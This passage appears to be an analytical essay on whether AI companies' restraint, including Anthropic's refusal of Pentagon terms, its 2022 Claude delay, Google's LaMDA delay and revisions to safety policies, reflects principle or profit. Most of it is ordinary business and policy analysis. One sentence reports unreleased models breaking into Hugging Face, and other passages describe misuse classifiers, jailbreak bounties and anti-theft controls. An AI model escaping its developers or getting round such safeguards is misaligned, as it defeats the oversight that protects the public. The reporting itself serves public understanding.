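The benefits appeared within hours. The April order quotes a message in which Amodei told employees that the public and the media saw them as heroes, and that Claude had risen to second place in the App Store. It also quotes the marketing publication Digiday, which suggested that the forgone $200 million might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The brief suggests that the refusal impressed people Anthropic would like to hire, though it doesn't show that any of them changed jobs.

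Anthropic then grew enormously:

| 2026 | Valuation | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| February, before the refusal | $380 billion | $14 billion a year |
| Around the start of June | About $965 billion | $47 billion a year |
| November share offering | $1.5 trillion | $33.2 billion over nine months |

The June figures come from Particle News, a news aggregator. The November valuation comes from *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026), and the nine-month revenue from *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the opening price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

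The sales figures don't show whether the refusal contributed to this growth. In February Anthropic reported that its sales had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At a tenfold pace, $14 billion a year would have become about $30 billion by the start of June, well short of the reported $47 billion. But growth may already have been speeding up before the refusal. Ramasamy swore that the annual rate of sales to the public sector had quadrupled between December and January. Better models could also have brought in customers who didn't care about the dispute.

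The government argued before Lin that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had not suffered. She replied that this reflected her order of 26 March, which had suspended the measures in her case. The order may explain why the losses stayed small, but it can't explain why Anthropic's valuation had grown to two and a half times as much by June. Investors were probably paying mainly for its models and sales.

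### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Amodei listed Hegseth's threats in his statement on 26 February, so he could expect to lose the Department's business. He could also expect some admiration, since newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks. He could hardly have predicted Claude's place in the App Store, let alone a record share offering nine months later.

It is hard to know how seriously Amodei took the threat of wider penalties. He had reasons to doubt it. No American company had ever received the supply-chain label, and he pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a security risk and an essential product. The Department also relied on Claude and kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Amodei may reasonably have thought that a firm refusal would win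 him a better contract, which would count as a bargaining gain.

Suppose that Anthropic expected to lose $150 million a year in Department business for certain, and another $2 billion if Hegseth carried out his threats. If Amodei put the chance of that at 10%, the expected loss was $350 million, or 2.5% of annual sales at the February rate. At 50%, it was $1.15 billion, or about 8%. To break even, Anthropic would have needed to expect equal benefits from the refusal. A company growing this fast might have hoped to gain 2.5% from good publicity, but 8% would have been a remarkable gain from one news story. These figures are invented, though the $2 billion is the low end of an estimate that Anthropic had reason to inflate. Even so, the refusal probably had a net expected cost unless Amodei thought the threats were mostly bluff.

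Anthropic's conduct in the days after 27 February is better evidence of its motives than the refusal itself, because by then it knew the threats were real. It responded to Hegseth's announcement by declaring that no punishment would change its position, and it did not give in, although no court order protected it until 26 March. But backing down had also become harder. If Amodei had accepted the Department's terms in March, he would have lost the new admirers and disappointed his own staff, so he held out partly to avoid that. He could also hope that a court would soon lift the penalties.

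### Unreliability as a reason

Amodei argued from both principle and readiness. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but his main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Department make the technology more reliable. Readiness also played a small part in the surveillance argument, since Anthropic warned the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

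If unreliability is the real objection to autonomous weapons, Anthropic should accept them once tests show that its models are reliable enough and proper oversight exists. In CSET's terms, the cost of refusing them is reducible, because research could remove the reason to refuse. The limit on surveillance, by contrast, should stay even if Claude becomes perfectly accurate. If Anthropic gave up both limits for a large contract while its models were no more reliable, both explanations would look doubtful.

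Claude's unreliability also lowers the net cost of refusing, because an AI-controlled weapon that killed the wrong people would badly damage the company that made the AI. But this explains only why Anthropic would not want Claude controlling weapons. Claude already did other military work well, and Hegseth himself praised its "exquisite capabilities". A company worried solely about product failures could have accepted the Department's terms with a written warning that the model was unfit for weapons. Anthropic instead risked all its military business.

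### Beliefs that suit the business

In June 2026 the analyst Ben Thompson offered a different account of Anthropic's restraint in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe, and that their safety policies keep turning out to be what a profit-seeking company would want.

Thompson's argument starts with the economics of AI models. Developers spend billions on a leading model, competitors copy its abilities cheaply, and customers switch to something almost as good. To escape this, a developer needs to own the product that people use every day and use the data from it to improve its models. Thompson finds a safety reason for each step. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all users' data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised not to keep any, saying it needed the data to catch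 people bypassing its safeguards. It justified Fable 5's limits on AI development by citing the danger of speeding up the whole field. Thompson expects it to restrict direct access to its models in the name of safety while selling more finished products of its own. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, often correctly.

Thompson doesn't accuse Anthropic of lying, and the overlap between its principles and its profits would be poor evidence if he did. People who believe that AI is dangerous may found a company whose customers want careful AI, and the two would then agree without anyone pretending. But a cynical company is about as likely as a sincere one to adopt a policy that serves both safety and profit (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the policy shouldn't change anyone's mind about motives in either direction.

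A sincere executive can also be biased, and may find the more profitable of two plausible safety arguments more convincing without noticing why. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. If his figure is right, that was a real sacrifice, but it also kept Claude away from possible competitors.

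Motives are easier to identify when safety and profit favor different actions. Thompson notes that Anthropic said it would not train on the data it kept, but took no step to guarantee this, such as storing the data with a third party. A company interested only in safety would have given up very little by doing so. If Anthropic later trains on the data, the commercial explanation will be much more plausible.

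The Pentagon dispute fits Thompson's pattern less well. He takes it as a sign that Anthropic wants the final say over how people use its models. That may be true, but the refusal was not obviously good for business in February. By the time he wrote in June, Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled, and almost any policy of a company growing that fast will look profitable in hindsight.

### Strong models kept in-house

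A company can also profit from withholding a model if it keeps using it internally. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies.

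Of the two proposals, stopping training requires a company to give up far more, because the company loses both the model and the sales. A company that keeps the model in-house loses the direct sales but can use the model for its own research, while competitors can't use it or copy it from its answers. It also saves the computing power that millions of customers would have needed. The models are valuable enough for these benefits to matter. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

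Some of the people Mills describes would keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. In June, Thompson had predicted that companies would do something close to this for commercial reasons. The employees who favour the plan may be entirely sincere, and many of them fear that executives will put profit first. But an executive who cared only about profit might come to favour it too.

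Keeping a model internal protects against customers who would misuse it, but does much less about a model that is hard to control. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that fears the model itself should restrict its own staff as well as its customers, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work on Astra in August. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. If the model was otherwise ready to train, the delay is better evidence of concern than a refusal to sell, because Anthropic's own researchers also had to wait for the model.

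## Two chatbots held back in 2022: Google and Anthropic compared

Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had LaMDA and Anthropic had the first Claude, both capable chatbots that the companies had not put on sale. Anthropic later said it had feared starting a race to build dangerous systems. Google's managers talked about accuracy, fairness and the company's reputation.

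Google and Anthropic both held back chatbots in 2022 but gave different reasons. An investigator can treat them as a matched comparison, which takes cases that are alike in most ways and checks whether the suspected cause and the result occur together. If Google held back LaMDA without fearing a race, then a company doesn't need that fear to hold back a chatbot, and Anthropic's delay alone is weak evidence that Anthropic had it. Google's behaviour helps an investigator estimate one half of the likelihood ratio, the chance that a company without the claimed motive would have waited anyway.

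The companies were too different for the comparison to show that Anthropic shared Google's motives. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. Anthropic had launched the year before and had about 50 employees. A chatbot that talked nonsense could have damaged the trust of Google's billions of existing users, a risk Anthropic barely faced because it had hardly any users.

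### From Meena to Bard

Google made a written commitment on AI in 2018, before it had a chatbot worth releasing. After employees protested against the company's military work, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced seven AI principles. They were meant to limit unfairly biased technology, among other things, and required AI to be "built and tested for safety". Around the same time, an engineer, Daniel De Freitas, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Google described it in a research paper in 2020, and the team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the principles on safety and fairness.

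If Nemade is right, this refusal looks more like restraint driven by commitment than anything Anthropic did in 2022. Google had already published its principles, and managers cited them when they refused. But the principles were so general that managers had to decide what counted as safe or fair enough. A manager who feared embarrassment could cite them as easily as one who feared harm, and Google's managers had reason to fear embarrassment. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users prompted it to express support for Hitler, and some Google employees worried about a repeat. People familiar with Google told the Journal that its executives were wary of risks to its reputation and search advertising.

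The requests continued. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, joined De Freitas. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. From 2020 the two researchers also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not offer a public demo.

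Google was much more open about LaMDA. In May 2021 Pichai played two recorded conversations at the company's main annual conference, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Google would hardly have advertised its chatbot there if it had been afraid of setting off a race, or published a paper about it if it had mainly wanted secrecy. It seems to have been worried about what LaMDA would say when members of the public asked the questions.

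Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version at the next conference, in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. He is not a neutral witness, because Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA and his story gives him a large part in events. If he is right, Google's decision depended on a public relations problem that had little to do with how well the chatbot worked.

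Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a startup that released its own chatbot software in 2022. Shazeer said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Their move was an accidental experiment, because within about a year the same researchers had launched similar technology at a company with no search business to protect. The experiment is imperfect because Character's users chatted with imitations of people like Socrates, and a made-up answer does less damage in such a chat than in a search engine.

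### How Google's standard moved

At a staff meeting in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more because people have to trust its answers, according to a copy of CNBC's report on Newsio (2022). Entrepreneur quoted Dean as saying Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". The two executives were speaking to worried staff and had reason to present Google's delay as caution. But their concern for the company's reputation is easy to believe, because it would have sounded better to speak only about protecting the public.

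Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA. Fortune (2023) reported that selected testers would get it first and the public a few weeks later. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot wasn't perfect.

Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that the company's responsible-AI lead, Jen Gennai, told colleagues they might have to compromise on some of these to release products faster. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but for fairness, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99%. In February one employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked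 the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

If the AI principles had been the main obstacle, we would expect Google to have released its chatbot once the chatbot met them. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may explain part of the change. But if LaMDA had improved enough, Gennai would not have needed to suggest a lower pass mark.

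Two of Google's leaders have since given explanations. In October 2025, Pichai said that in "a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. He said the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not yet have been "okay with Google putting out that product" (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). Two months later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter. He told a Stanford audience that Google had invested too little in the technology and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*).

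Brin's account deserves more weight because he was admitting a mistake. Pichai's makes the delay sound like months, although the team had been asking to release its chatbot since at least 2020. But both men described a fear of putting Google's name on an unreliable product, and neither mentioned the AI principles. The readiness and reputational motives were hard to separate, since LaMDA's unreliability would have caused the embarrassment. Together they were probably enough to stop the release. The principles may have made it easier to refuse De Freitas in 2020, but there is little sign that Google would have agreed to a release without them.

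### Three accounts of why Claude waited

Anthropic gave its first public explanation on 8 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release and six days before it launched Claude. Amodei gave one account to Perrigo in 2024 and another in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026.

| | Why Anthropic waited | Why it later released Claude | What waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
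| Company post, 2023 | To use Claude for safety research | Claude was no longer so far ahead of public models | Not mentioned |
| Interview with Perrigo, 2024 | To continue internal safety testing and avoid triggering a race | Not explained | Probably billions of dollars, in Perrigo's estimate |
| Podcast, 2026 | To avoid an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI safely | Another company had started the race | "Very commercially expensive", including the lead in consumer AI |

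Safety research and safety testing are different reasons for keeping a model in-house. Researchers can study a model to learn how to make later models safe, even if the company never plans to sell it. Testing checks whether the model itself is fit to release, so a company that waits only for tests should launch when the model passes. Anthropic described research in 2023, Perrigo described testing in 2024, and by 2026 Amodei was talking mostly about the AI race.

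The first account already implied the race, so the change is smaller than it looks. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems was smaller. The size of that gap affects how strongly a release would have spurred competitors, but not how useful Claude was for research. Anthropic made the remark while explaining that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and elsewhere in the post it warned about competitive races. The accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis, though the later emphasis is more flattering to Anthropic, and Amodei described the cost in 2026, when it was clear how large the market had become.

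None of these accounts dates from the time of the decision, and no memos, messages or minutes from then have become public. The timing is also unclear, since Anthropic wrote that it trained Claude in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo wrote that the company finished it that summer.

The closest documents and recollections predate 2022. To Vima carried a Wall Street Journal report on a long memo that Amodei wrote as he was leaving OpenAI in late 2020. In the memo, he distinguished companies that try to improve the world by selling products from "public-good" companies that research safety and address the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The same report describes a 2016 argument in which Amodei told an OpenAI co-founder that it would be better to tell the government about sensitive matters, such as the speed of AI progress, before telling the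 public.

Amodei evidently had doubts about selling and publicising AI long before Claude existed, which makes his later account more plausible. But he wrote the memo during a bitter quarrel in which OpenAI was his example of a market company, and the memo would have been a good way to recruit colleagues to a new company. A company also can't use a ratio of 75 to 25 to decide whether to release a particular chatbot.

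### Could Anthropic have sold it?

Anthropic may not have been able to serve many customers in the summer of 2022. When it launched Claude the following March, a spokesperson said the company had been investing in infrastructure to serve its models "for several months" and was confident it could meet demand, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. That investment probably began in the autumn or early winter, after Anthropic had decided to wait.

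This is only moderate evidence for the readiness motive. Anthropic could have sold Claude to a few businesses in 2022 and made the rest wait, which is roughly what it did in 2023, when organisations had to request access. The missing infrastructure may also have been a result of the decision to hold Claude back, since a company that plans to keep a model for its own researchers has no reason to build a system for serving the public.

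The date when customers first got access to Claude could test Amodei's account better. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude* (2023) that it had spent "the past few months" testing Claude privately with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. TechCrunch dated an earlier closed test to late 2022. If outsiders first used Claude in December, that fits Amodei's statement that Anthropic waited until someone else had released a chatbot, but if they first used it in October, Anthropic was already preparing a product before ChatGPT was released. A small private test that early would still be consistent with his fear of a race, since it might have gone unnoticed, but it would make Anthropic's conduct in 2022 look more like the early stages of an ordinary product launch.

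ChatGPT started the race, as Amodei says, and it also showed that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot. A company waiting for someone else to go first and a company waiting for evidence of demand would both have launched in the months that followed, so the public launch date doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

### Was there a promise?

Anthropic had no published rule requiring the delay. In the March 2023 post, it wrote only that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" soon, and it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Several people have suggested, however, that Anthropic's leaders privately made a commitment.

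Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest funders, reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, later recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build leading models for its own safety research, but would sell only second-best ones and wait for others to go first.

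If Gwern remembers correctly, Amodei was already describing roughly the policy he set out in 2026 a month before ChatGPT appeared. That would be good evidence that he did not invent the fear of a race afterwards to explain a missed opportunity. But Gwern published his recollection more than a year after the conversation, knowing how events had turned out, and no recording or notes have become public.

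People also disagree about whether such a statement was a commitment. Some Anthropic employees reportedly said that holding back from the frontier had been a strategic priority at the time, but never an explicit commitment. The company's defenders add that people who worry about AI tend to mistake a loose description of current plans for a solemn promise. Critics doubt that several quite different people misunderstood Amodei in the same way, especially since the misunderstanding would have helped Anthropic attract money and staff.

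Both sides could be partly right, because Amodei could have sincerely described a plan and let his listeners believe it was firmer than it was. The dates matter more for explaining the delay. A conversation in October can't have caused a decision made in the summer, although it could have made the decision harder to reverse in November. An assurance to an early funder could have come before that decision, but nobody has established when Moskovitz formed his impression or exactly what Amodei told him.

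In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable publicly available AI system at the time. The release would have broken a standing promise to release only second-best models, but it fits a plan that applied only until the race began, which is how Amodei now describes it. He told the podcast that 2022 was a "one-time overhang", meaning Anthropic briefly had a model more powerful than anything on the market. His explanation is coherent, but it also means the reason for holding back disappeared just as the chatbot market became enormous. Anyone who had funded or joined Anthropic because of the private assurance learned in 2024 that it offered them no protection.

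### What the delay signalled and what it did

CSET devoted one of its three case studies of costly signals to the release of language models. The case study praised Anthropic for giving up possible revenue until another company had released a comparable product. In its interpretation, Anthropic wanted to encourage more careful habits in the industry and did not expect to recover the money later through a larger market share. Helen Toner, one of its authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in flattering a competitor.

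Anthropic's delay was probably a weaker signal than it looked in 2023, because the signal's strength depends on what Anthropic expected to lose, not on the billions that people calculated later. Four people familiar with OpenAI's plans told Reuters that the company had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Brin says that Google did not take the technology very seriously. If two of the companies best placed to judge saw no urgent reason to sell a chatbot, Anthropic may not have expected to lose much by waiting a few months. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, but that is a reporter's description, written after ChatGPT had brought both to OpenAI.

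The same Reuters report raises the possibility that Claude brought the race forward by about four months, even though Anthropic had held it back and only a small circle had used it. In mid-November 2022, rumours of the chatbot reached Altman, who told his staff to produce a competing one as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. This is compatible with the Reuters account because he is comparing what happened with a world in which Anthropic released Claude in the summer of 2022, whereas what Reuters' sources said suggests a comparison with a world in which OpenAI never heard about Claude. Even if the delay failed as a precaution, it could have been sincere. The rumours would count against Amodei's stated motive only if he had expected them to reach OpenAI and done nothing to prevent it.

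### Closer matches than Google

Google's example shows that a company can hold back a chatbot without fearing a race, but most of Google's reasons did not apply to Anthropic. Character and OpenAI are closer matches, since neither had a search business or a brand that billions of people relied on for facts. Character released its chatbot in 2022, as soon as its founders were free to, and OpenAI released one within two weeks of deciding to hurry. Their quick releases make Anthropic's wait a little harder to explain by ordinary business motives. But OpenAI had also gone months without releasing models that could have powered a chatbot, and it had not cited a principle as the reason.

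Suppose an investigator estimates a 0.9 chance that Anthropic would wait until after ChatGPT if it feared a race. Without that fear, the chance might be 0.5, given that one startup released early and another was drifting towards a release the following March. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, or about 2.6 decibels, so the delay alone is only weak evidence that Anthropic feared a race. Gwern's recollection would be stronger evidence for an investigator who trusts his memory.

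The evidence makes it likely that Amodei really was worried about a race and that Anthropic made a discretionary safety judgment to hold Claude back. The decision was easier because the company was not equipped to serve the public and nobody yet knew how much a chatbot could earn. Those conditions might have delayed Claude anyway, perhaps until the end of the year. There is no good evidence that an earlier commitment caused the delay. Google, which had published its principles first, was willing to relax its standards for meeting them within a few months of a competitor's launch.

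## What one company does when its own rule starts to bind

Anthropic had no written rule about releases until September 2023, so its earlier delay of the first Claude couldn't show whether it would keep one. The Responsible Scaling Policy it published that month tied its safeguards to triggers, such as a model's ability to help with a certain kind of weapon. Outsiders can therefore predict what Anthropic will do when a model reaches a trigger, and then check whether it did. The company may follow the policy, interpret it as requiring less, or rewrite it.

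For the policy's first 20 months, Anthropic released every model under its baseline safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests. Its clean record in that period is therefore weak evidence that it would follow the policy when doing so was harder.

Some minor requirements did bind. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the specific margin with a more general requirement. Its explanation, that the old deadline had led to hurried testing, is plausible. But an observer in 2024 could already have noticed that Anthropic tended to loosen rules it found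 hard to keep.

### The third safety level

Claude Opus 4 was the first model to test one of the policy's main thresholds. Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025 under stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The policy requires these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

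*Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's rule requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, so on a plain reading the rule required them. The company nevertheless called its decision a precaution and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests were reassuring. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that a TIME article, which appeared briefly before the launch, instead presented Opus 4 as the first model to trigger the protections. The wording matters because a company can more easily drop safeguards it has called a precaution than ones it has admitted its rule requires.

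The safeguards were substantial. Anthropic added classifiers that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower systems look for misuse that the classifiers missed, and outside researchers can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers where the model is stored. This makes a large model slow to copy, which gives the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

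Anthropic described the extra computing cost of the classifiers as moderate and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. These are installment costs in CSET's sense, and the company has continued to bear them. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised to maintain or improve these protections, and the July 2026 version contains the same promise. That persistence is better evidence of commitment than the launch was. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the safeguards delayed Opus 4, so the rule made the model somewhat more expensive to sell but didn't prevent its sale.

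### A change eight days before the launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from the attackers it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

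Anthropic argued in the changelog that the danger it had in mind required many people to get access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable a year earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, thought the change might significantly reduce the required level of security.

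The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old standard by the launch date and changed the standard rather than delay the launch. Or its staff may have read the rule closely for the first time because they were about to apply it, and found that it required something unnecessary. An internal assessment from early May of whether Anthropic met the old standard would help a lot in telling these apart. If Anthropic already met it, the change made no difference to the launch. If it didn't, Anthropic complied with its rule only because it had changed the rule first.

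### Whether the rule did the work

Anthropic might have added the same safeguards without a policy because it was worried about biological weapons. One reason to think the rule mattered is that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, Opus 4, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the rule required them and to start improving them early. A rule can therefore change a company's behaviour well before any model triggers it.

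The way Anthropic applied the safeguards also suggests that it was following its rule. It checked its measures against each criterion in its written standard and, as the policy requires, confirmed that Opus 4 did not need the next level up. On the same day, it released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the new protections because that model had not come close to the threshold. A company that mainly wanted to look cautious would have had little reason to treat the two models differently, though a company worried about weapons might well have done so even without a rule.

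The rule probably determined which safeguards Anthropic built and when they were ready, while worry about weapons explains why the company wrote the rule. On that reading, Level 3 is the clearest case in Anthropic's history of a commitment leading to restraint, though the restraint was mild. The company held back much more with Mythos Preview in 2026, when by its own account the policy didn't require it to.

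OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as its first product with "High" capability in biology under the Preparedness Framework and, like Anthropic, added safeguards for the launch. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

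The resemblance makes it less likely that the precautions were specific to Anthropic's culture or its chief executive. But it doesn't show whether the rule or the worry led to them, because both companies had a rule and were worried, and their thresholds were similar. OpenAI may also have been reluctant to look less careful than Anthropic had in May. Isolating the frameworks' effect would require a comparison with a developer that had an equally capable model and no such rule.

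### The promise to pause

Adding classifiers is cheap compared with halting the development of a model. Anthropic's promises about halting changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026:

| Version | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | To manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training or delay a release if necessary |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
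| February 2026 | To delay if it clearly leads in building a highly capable model, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |

Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise about finances from the 2024 version of its policy without mentioning this in the changelog. It was open about the larger change in February 2026. It wrote that the earlier policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy commits it to doing that alone only when it is clearly ahead, and the commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Otherwise, it publishes reports on the risks and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them.

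Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A company makes a promise in advance for the same reason, so the constraint that made the old rule awkward also made it valuable.

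The old rule was also getting closer to binding. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult. The assessments had become more subjective than the company liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. As with Opus 4, Anthropic did much of what the rule required without conceding that the rule applied.

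### Would a lone pause have helped?

Tech Trenches, a newsletter by an engineer who had recommended Anthropic to others, took the rewrite as proof that a company abandons any commitment that becomes a disadvantage. The writer thought Kaplan's logic was sound, and found that worrying because nobody had needed to lie. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but preferred that it break them officially rather than silently. The AI governance research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

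Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, and its premise about competitors is at least plausible. But it is in tension with Anthropic's belief in its own influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. If Anthropic's example influences competitors that much, a pause might also influence them somewhat. Amodei could reply that competitors copy practices that help them recruit, and that a long pause is too expensive to copy.

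Anthropic could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023, but it made the promise anyway. One explanation is that the people behind such policies never expected a company to stop alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped promote such policies, says that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. The author hoped company policies would become a floor for regulation if there was enough political will, and thought they might be the best available protection if there was not.

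Readers would not have gathered that, though the designers may have privately expected it. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quoted an earlier description of these commitments, in which companies would delay development "if needed" so that safeguards could be ready in time. The participant said it would be odd to read this as having a silent exception for cases where competitors carried on. The same piece acknowledged elsewhere that voluntary commitments might be hard to enforce across the industry. So the designers had seen the problem, and the 2026 rewrite added a condition to the rule that at least some of them had in mind from the beginning.

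### What happens when a rival is careless

OpenAI added a clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, that allows it to relax its safeguards after a competitor's careless release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, then admit the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

Both companies let their obligations depend on competitors, but they treat doubt differently. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it has confirmed that a competitor is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so they will often be in doubt. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, while Anthropic doesn't have to delay, so OpenAI's condition about competitors is more demanding on paper.

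OpenAI's clause is also easier to test, because a competitor's release is public and OpenAI has promised to say so if it lowers its safeguards in response. Suppose it weakens its protection against biological misuse a month after a competitor launches a similar model with no such protection. If OpenAI announces the change and shows that its safeguards are still stronger, it has used an exception it wrote in advance. If it makes the change quietly, it has broken the rule. Either way, outsiders learn that its restraint depended on what competitors did, which they could not have learned while every competitor behaved well.

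### What the valuation dates can show

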